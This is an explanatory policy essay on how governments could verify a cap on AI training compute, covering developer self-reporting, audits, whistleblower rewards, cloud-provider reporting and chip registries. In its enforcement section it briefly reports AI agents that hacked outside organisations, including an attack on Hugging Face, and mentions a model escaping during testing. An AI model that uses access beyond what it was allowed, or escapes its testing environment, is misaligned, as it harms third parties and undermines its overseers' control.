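Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government was willing to accept and did not follow from the science. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

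Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies the episode to a US–Chinese agreement under which each side would declare training runs above a compute threshold. An inspector can show that a particular building contains no forbidden cluster, but cannot prove that a country has none, however many buildings turn out to be empty. The parties therefore have to agree on how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Engineers can estimate what each standard would require, but not decide which is good enough. Opponents of a treaty can cite any conceivable way to cheat as proof that it is unverifiable.

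More monitoring may not settle disputes about compliance. Daley points out that the data needed to check a run can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, or which facilities do military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rival with more doubt and stronger reasons to demand intrusive checks. Better analytical software can worsen this problem by extracting more secrets from the same data. Daley proposes systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they collected. It is unknown whether such systems would withstand a hostile state.

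Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, though it considers such agreements fragile. A hard cap would probably need more oversight than most agreements. Daley's example lets both sides keep developing AI and mainly protects them from surprise, whereas a cap would hold back a side that complies while one that cheats moves ahead.

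Daley recommends detecting "consequential cheating" early enough to respond. Breakout time, which is how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the cap, makes that standard measurable. If governments need 180 days to find a hidden cluster, confirm what it is doing and stop it, then at 40 per cent utilisation a cap of 10^27 FLOP would let them tolerate hidden clusters of up to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than most data centres contain. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they could tolerate only about 160.

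## Self-reporting by developers, audits and whistleblowers

A developer knows better than anyone how much compute its training run uses, because it plans the run, pays for the chips and keeps the logs. The cheapest way to enforce a cap is therefore to require developers to declare their chips, data centres or training runs, and to punish false declarations. Governments have tried versions of this three times for large AI models. All three set reporting thresholds rather than caps, so there is no evidence yet of how developers report when an honest figure would make their run illegal.

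### Three reporting regimes

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | since January 2026 |
| Who reports | companies training or planning models above 10^26 FLOP | providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
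| What they report | training plans, security measures, safety test results | that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it | safety framework, facts about each new model, serious incidents |
| When | quarterly, under a proposed rule | within two weeks | at release; incidents within 15 days |
| Who checks | Commerce Department | the European Commission's AI Office | California's attorney general |
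| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government demand information from industry. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the order's reporting requirements as extensive. Companies had to report planned training runs, which is the information the enforcer of a cap most needs. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to compel such reports. Commerce proposed a permanent rule that September, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. The filings stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate they were. The Act's $10,000 fine would not deter a company that spends $100 million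 on a run, although the threat of prison might deter its executives. Lying to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

The European Union's notification duty can also apply before training ends. Providers have two weeks to notify from when they learn that a model will pass the threshold, which they usually know once they have allocated the chips. They must also record the training compute in the model's technical documentation. As WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a formal request as well as for breaking the rule itself.

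SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to report how much they used. A developer that falsely claimed its model used less than 10^26 FLOP would be claiming exemption from the law, and the state would need other evidence to disprove the claim. The maximum penalty is about 1 per cent of what Clark estimates a training run of that size would cost.

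A federal bill introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026 would set higher penalties. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting 100 days could cost up to $25 million.

### Enforcement so far

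The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mills gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened stronger measures in September, saying the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A recall would come too late to enforce a training cap, because the forbidden model would already exist.

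Two incidents from the summer have tested how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes during testing. A cap would have to cover unreleased models explicitly, since a developer could train one above the limit and use it only internally.

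The AI Office may also be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. The first public dispute over the law began with a comparison of OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that the company has since broken the law at least three times by releasing models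 without these tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Outsiders could spot the alleged gap because the framework and the model reports were public, but they could not check a declared compute figure this way because the logs behind it are private.

California has had more trouble getting information that OpenAI has not published. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued about seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages,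 and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

None of these disputes concerns a false compute figure, so they are little evidence of how often developers would misreport one. They do suggest how slowly a reluctant company may hand over records. Seven weeks is more than enough time for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. One remedy is to make refusing to hand over records an offence in itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could define a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it hides a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

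Outside auditors could check declarations before any dispute arises. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares these auditors to financial accounting firms. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also describes an early problem with independence, in which OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of AI usage that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. An auditor that depends on the audited company for money or access has a reason to avoid harsh findings, so a cap would probably need auditors chosen by the government and funded by a levy on developers.

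OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Accounting for all of a company's compute

An auditor who sees only the declared total for one training run cannot tell whether the company also ran another. Verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD, would account for everything a company's chips do. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such accounts, because companies could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. This is equally true of rules that do not mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally.

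Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure, to which Lifland adds a check of the company's chip inventory:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents involved in starting them.
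2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate the work that could make AI more capable from the rest. Work that advances both capability and safety counts as capabilities work.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category.
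5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure. The logged and idle hours should add up to the hours available from the company's known stock of chips.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 per cent for serving customers, 4 per cent for classifiers that look for misuse and 4 per cent for other research, and leaves 7 per cent idle.

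The scheme is meant to limit the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research, which its example cuts to 20 per cent. Its logs could also help to enforce a cap on individual training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours and a run of 10^27 FLOP about 700 million. An auditor could add up the GPU-hours of all jobs that contributed to one model and compare the total with the cap.

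Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. The 6 per cent figure is a forecast for an audit system that does not exist yet, and it assumes that companies and auditors adopt the additional measures.

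The usefulness of that accuracy would depend on the cap. Suppose an auditor could lose track of 6 per cent of the compute at a company with a million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 60,000 chips would take about 16 months to reach 10^27 FLOP but less than 12 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. The totals alone would therefore give good warning of a breach of a 10^27 FLOP cap but almost none for a 10^24 FLOP cap.

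The random sample of projects could catch smaller runs. If the same company divided its compute as in Dean and Larsen's example, it would spend about 13 million GPU-hours over two weeks on research outside the capabilities category. A run of 10^24 FLOP mislabelled as a single project of this kind would use about 5 per cent of those hours. Because larger projects are more likely to be selected, a sample of 30 would include the run about 80 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to recognise it from its description, perhaps days after it had ended.

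Classifying research as safety or capability work is a weak point, because much research improves both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding part of the problem by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Under the simplest rule in that proposal, a company would spend all its compute on serving outside customers, so auditors would have no permitted research to classify.

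An audit of declared chips cannot find chips that the company never declared, or work that another company does on its behalf. Two of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most are using outside compute and mislabelling capabilities research, and they want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither. They also warn that employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. To deter lying, they would first place the disclosures in the safety framework required by SB 53, and later move them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully.

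### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees may know about work that never appears in an auditor's records. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, whereas the chip functions and monitoring devices they examine need substantial research. They say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

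A forbidden run is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If 100 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that the enforcer hears about it is 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A violator who chose loyal staff would lower these chances, and a programme that made reporting safe and profitable would raise them.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if those staff report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it offers no reward for reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protected group is narrow, so a technician or purchasing clerk, who might be the first to notice undeclared chips, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU,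 people working with AI providers can report suspected violations through a secure tool, and the European Commission promises in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) to keep the information confidential.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, also pays for information. Under a programme that Congress created in 2010, a person whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. One award in 2023 was nearly $279 million.

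A bill before Congress, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would apply the same percentages to violations of US export controls, such as chip smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. The bill still needs the approval of the House of Representatives. *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on wtfvote.us lists it as "held at the desk", meaning that the House has received it but not sent it to a committee.

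The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would let people report anonymously, including through a lawyer, although the Commerce Department could ask for their identity before paying an award. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages plus legal costs. People who are not US citizens could also claim awards. Compliance staff and internal auditors could claim them only if they had reported the problem within the company at least 120 days earlier or met another exception.

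A cap would need a similar programme, with some changes. The bill gives Commerce 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and open an investigation. In that time, about 480 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP, while reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about 480,000. A low cap therefore requires officials who can act on a tip within hours or days.

The award formula also suits a cap badly. A tip that stops a run before it breaks the limit is the most valuable kind, but it might lead to no fine and so no award. Awards would also vary widely with the size of the fine. A share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be worth $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The same share of an EU fine set at 3 per cent of a company's €50 billion turnover would be worth €150 million to €450 million. A programme for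 a cap could instead pay from a dedicated fund, with a large minimum award for information that prevents a violation.

Without waiting for a tip, inspectors can also interview engineers, operators and managers separately, then compare their answers with each other and with the workload logs. Routine interviews also protect employees who want to talk, because meeting the inspectors does not make them stand out if everyone has to do it. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews work only if accomplices cannot lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

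The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how American companies use their compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors who have the same access as privileged employees.

### When declarations are enough

Self-reporting with audits and whistleblower rewards could probably enforce a domestic cap of 10^27 FLOP reasonably well. Few companies have enough chips to reach the cap within a few months, and many employees would know about a training run that large. A government can question those employees under oath, and their employer has much to lose.

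Penalties would have to be much higher than most of those now in force. If a company expected to gain €1 billion from a forbidden model and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a fine would deter it only if it exceeded €2 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would reach that level only for a company with a turnover of about €67 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would hardly deter the company at all. Prison sentences for executives, or barring the company from using its chips, might deter smaller developers better than fines.

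A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce this way. Far more organisations have enough chips to break it, and a small group of people who trust each other could do the work. Honest companies would still file declarations, which would help the enforcer narrow the search, but the most worrying developers would be those that filed nothing.

The same tools are much less effective between rival states, whatever the level of the cap. A government that hides its own project controls the auditors' access, decides which employees inspectors may meet, and can choose staff for their loyalty. It can also punish informants far more severely than a company can. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Fines would not deter a state laboratory, since it would pay them to its own government. A foreign government could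 offer informants asylum and money, but it would have to fund the rewards itself. A programme like the one in the American bill pays informants a share of the fines it collects, and the United States could rarely collect a fine from another country's laboratory.

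## Reporting by cloud providers

A developer that files no declaration may still have to rent chips from a cloud provider, which then knows something about the training run. Cloud providers own data centres and rent out the computers inside them, often by the hour. The biggest include Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China. Few companies can afford to build large clusters, so a regulator could monitor many AI developers by supervising a small number of cloud providers, which already meter their customers' usage for billing.

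*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) compares cloud providers to banks, which check their clients and help governments detect money laundering. It proposes four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they would store data on how much computing each customer used. As verifiers, they would check a customer's account of its work against those data, and as enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

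Cloud providers would help a cap most by acting as enforcers. An inspector who discovers a forbidden run in a private data centre still has to get somebody to stop it, but a provider can close the customer's account itself, as providers routinely do for other reasons. A provider could also refuse any booking large enough to break the cap until the customer proved that the work was legal.

Reporting depends on knowing who the customer is. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose adapting the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. Providers would have to detect when a single entity was posing as several customers, and the government could make spot checks. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers commission intelligence reports on a company's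 ultimate owners, as banks do. Checks this thorough are practical only if few customers need them.

### What a provider can see

Providers normally cannot read a customer's code or training data, and their contracts usually forbid them to try. They can still learn much from their billing and maintenance records. Heim and colleagues surveyed these records, partly through interviews with six providers.

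| Information | What it reveals about a large training run | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (company, owners, login locations) | who is behind the work | customers can falsify much of it |
| Payment (bank and tax details, size of the bill) | which accounts belong together, and roughly how much computing they bought | the payer may be a middleman |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | the most computation the customer could have done | does not show what the chips did |
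| Network layout and traffic | whether the chips could work on one model, and whether they seem to be doing so | typical patterns change as training methods change |
| Power and utilisation | how hard the chips worked, and whether the load was as steady as in most large training runs | not every provider records utilisation for each chip |

The number of chips and the hours booked are the most useful items to report for enforcing a cap, because a customer can hardly falsify them. Suppose a customer books 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At full speed the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so no training run in that booking can be larger. At 40 per cent utilisation the total is 10^26 FLOP. The provider knows the upper limit when it accepts the booking, but not whether the customer will train one large model, train ten small ones, or serve an existing model to the public.

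Network, power and utilisation readings help answer that question. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that real clusters are more varied, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error results in a false report to a regulator.

Newer results are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training and other work. Their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work. On the hardest disguised cases, which were of a kind new to the software, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The experiments used at most eight chips at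 a time, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to a cluster of 29,000.

### American rules since 2023

As well as requiring developers to report, President Biden's 2023 order required US cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to implement this. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes and verify every foreign customer, including those who rented no AI chips. Critics said this broad requirement would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

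The proposal would have been only a partial template for a cap. It did not cover American customers, and Heim and colleagues point out that the government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that the model might later be dangerous. The order's revocation removed the basis for the training reports, and Commerce apparently never finalized the rule.

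Since then, American policy has focused on stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, cites reports that China may be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent. If one customer could run all of these chips together at 40 per cent utilisation, that customer would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks.

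The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has held since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology where that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House of Representatives approved the bill on 12 January 2026. A Senate version, which Senator McCormick's office announced in December 2025, is narrower. According to IAPS, it covers customers who rent the machines and run their own software, but not those who train a model through a service that manages the machines for them. IAPS wants the Senate to close that gap, since a customer can train a large model either way.

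IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a milder bill from June, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help honest providers that fear breaching a customer's confidence, but it would not make a provider report a customer it preferred to keep.

In mid-November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, effective immediately, without waiting for Congress. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block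 China from indirect access to American AI*. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes. Given the bureau's earlier view of its own powers, the rule may be open to legal challenge until the Remote Access Security Act passes, and Tang mentions only the House's approval of that bill.

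These measures would give the enforcer of a cap better customer records. But they regulate who may use the chips, and none of the duties described in these accounts depends on the size of a training run.

### One run at four providers

Suppose the law caps training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer uses twice that, 10^26 FLOP, to train a model on chips rented from four providers. Each provider supplies about 7,200 H100s for 100 days, which at 40 per cent utilisation comes to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because this is half the cap, each provider could honestly report that its customer had obeyed the law. Someone would have to add the four figures together to detect the violation.

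The run passes the cap on day 50, when each provider has counted only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Quarterly reports would arrive about 40 days too late. If the providers reported large bookings in advance, an authority could add them up before the run started.

Banks have a similar problem with "structuring", in which criminals split a large payment into sums too small for the bank to report. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers share information to detect customers who split a large training run across providers to avoid being reported. A single authority would probably do this better than the providers, who compete for the same customers and may record one company under different names.

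*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that such an authority could usually spot a divided run. In the proposed scheme, each provider verifies its customers' identities, estimates the computation, speed and network capacity of every large job, and reports the results. Software then adds up each customer's jobs across providers and over time, and an inspector looks into any customer whose total computation or combined speed is too high. The reports could use code numbers in place of names. A customer trying to disguise a job can add activity but can't remove the computation that training needs, so the job still counts. Seferis and Fist say the scheme could fail if the separate parts of a run hardly needed to communicate, a method nobody had shown to work for frontier models.

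Their argument rests on assumptions about what providers can do, and they did not test it on real cloud records. Some of the assumptions also suit a high cap much better than a low one. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest looking at individual jobs of about 10^24 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the limit. At the same ratio, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would mean reporting jobs of 10^25 FLOP or more, which cost at least about $10 million each by Clark's estimate. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would mean reporting jobs of 10^22 FLOP or more. A job of 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $10,000, so the authority would have to sort through the work of a great many small companies and university laboratories.

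Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run. This assumption is reasonable for runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but a few hundred H100s are enough to exceed MIRI's cap, and far more companies can rent out that many.

The scheme's definition of success is a harder problem under a hard cap. A customer counts as "effectively safe" if the scheme forces a secret run to take three years or more, on the assumption that other developers will have moved ahead by then. A hard cap is meant to stop other developers from moving ahead, so a violator who took three years would still end up with a model that nobody else was allowed to train. The authority would therefore have to keep adding up a customer's jobs for much longer.

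### Gaps in coverage

Many leading developers do not rent compute from an independent company. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon respectively. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute as to a customer's. But the report would then come from the developer itself, or from a partner that profits from its success, so it would not be much more independent than a self-report. For these cases, Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly licences that a dishonest provider could lose.

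The technical readings are also less trustworthy when the developer owns the chips. A customer who rents chips controls only its own software, while an owner could switch off the readings or replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their method works against owners only if the chips have protections against such tampering. Those protections would be hardware-enabled mechanisms, so the method can help enforce a cap on rented chips years before it can help enforce one on chips that developers own.

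Resellers create a different gap because they rent computing in bulk and sell it in smaller amounts, so the original provider may know only the reseller's name. The January 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers. Enforcing a cap would require every company in the chain, including domestic ones, to do the same and to report its usage figures to the authority.

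Providers abroad can be harder to supervise. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tang reports that it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. If only one country adopts strict rules, some customers will move to providers elsewhere, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Heim and colleagues therefore propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that refused to adopt the standards might lose access to advanced chips. That threat works only while the United States and its allies control chip production, and it could reduce American chipmakers' sales.

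Privacy law is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, because European data protection law protects individuals much more than companies, and few private individuals rent thousands of AI chips. Commercial secrecy matters more, since companies would like to know when a rival has started a large run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers well, but pooled reports would then miss runs divided among providers, because none of the four providers in the example above had any reason for suspicion. To catch divided runs, an authority has to receive reports on every large job, including legitimate ones, and must keep them secret.

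Foreign governments may not trust a cloud provider to act independently of its home government. In 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked. The Chinese government would not want Microsoft to hold Chinese laboratories' training records, and the US government would have little reason to trust a report from Alibaba that a Chinese state project had stayed below the cap.

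## Chip registries, sales records and purchases

Cloud providers can report only on the chips they rent out. But when a developer or government runs its own chips, the companies that made and sold them usually have records. A chip registry would combine those records into an official list of who holds each AI chip and where, updated at every transfer. The enforcer could then do chip accounting, which means comparing the chips made and sold with the chips declared to see how many are missing.

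### From the factory to the scrapyard

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. A registry meant to last for years would also have to cover resale and scrapping. The reporting could be divided like this:

| Stage | Who reports | What the registry records | How an inspector can check |
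|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | chip factory and packaging plant | a serial number for every working chip | compare with the wafers and memory used |
| First sale | chip designer, such as Nvidia | the buyer | sales ledger and payment |
| Assembly | server maker, such as Dell | which chips are in which server, and who bought it | shipping and customs papers |
| Resale | seller and buyer, separately | the new holder | see whether the two reports match |
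| Installation | data centre operator | the site and server rack | visit and count |
| Scrapping | owner and recycler | the serial number of the destroyed chip | watch the destruction |

Every chip would then have one holder at any time, who must be able to present it. If a seller reports a sale but no buyer reports a purchase, the seller remains responsible for the chip.

Nvidia's sales records would not be enough, because chip designers often do not sell to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tells Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Scher and colleagues would collect records from designers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq) and from server makers (Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo).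 Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses many of them itself, so there may be no sale to a customer. A registry would need delivery records from the supplier Broadcom, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

Someone has to verify that scrapped chips are destroyed, because owners could otherwise most easily explain a missing chip by saying they threw it away. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site. They also suggest monitoring the repair trade.

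Random spot checks would show whether the registry is accurate. If a share f of the registered chips are not where they should be, a random sample of n chips has a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of including at least one of them. Suppose a registry lists 20 million chips, each equal to an H100, and a violator has secretly moved 290,000 of them, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A sample of about 210 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 290 chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 210,000 for the same chance of finding one missing. Honest owners also lose track of chips, so one missing chip would justify questions rather than sanctions.

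Inspectors could start this work without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits to data centres in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Software that lists an owner's inventory would be cheaper, but Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers found such tools not secure enough. The researchers examined five kinds of location check, and only physical inspections and a remote method based on signal delays met all their criteria. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the remote method with a central registry.

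Staffing would be a problem at first. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar says BIS, the US export control agency, already struggles to carry out its checks with a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar does not expect that to close the gap. She suggests reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and having the agency accredit private auditors to do some of the work.

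### Why the supply chain makes a registry feasible

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, so a registry could begin at a handful of factories. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

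This concentration lets an enforcer count the same chips in several independent ways. Suppose a chip model uses eight memory stacks, the memory makers delivered 8.2 million stacks for it, and the registry lists one million chips. The 200,000 leftover stacks would be enough for another 25,000 chips, and the designer would have to show that the stacks were spares, defective parts or unsold stock. Outsiders can already attempt a rough version of this calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates the leading designers' quarterly use of advanced wafers, CoWoS wafers and high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and 2025. An authority with access to the companies' ledgers could be much more accurate.

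Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If the cap fell far enough, simpler chips might be enough to break it, and a secret factory would become more realistic. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centres that used its chips.

Chips made in China are a more immediate gap because a foreign enforcer cannot read the factories' records unless a treaty allows it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even so, figures from Voronoi, a data visualisation site, put Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents. In a single cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, these would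 reach 10^27 FLOP in about seven months and 10^24 FLOP in little more than five hours. The United States would therefore want inspectors in Chinese chip factories under either cap, and China would presumably ask for the same access to the suppliers of American companies.

### How many chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's public estimates to roughly account for who owns the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten believe further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

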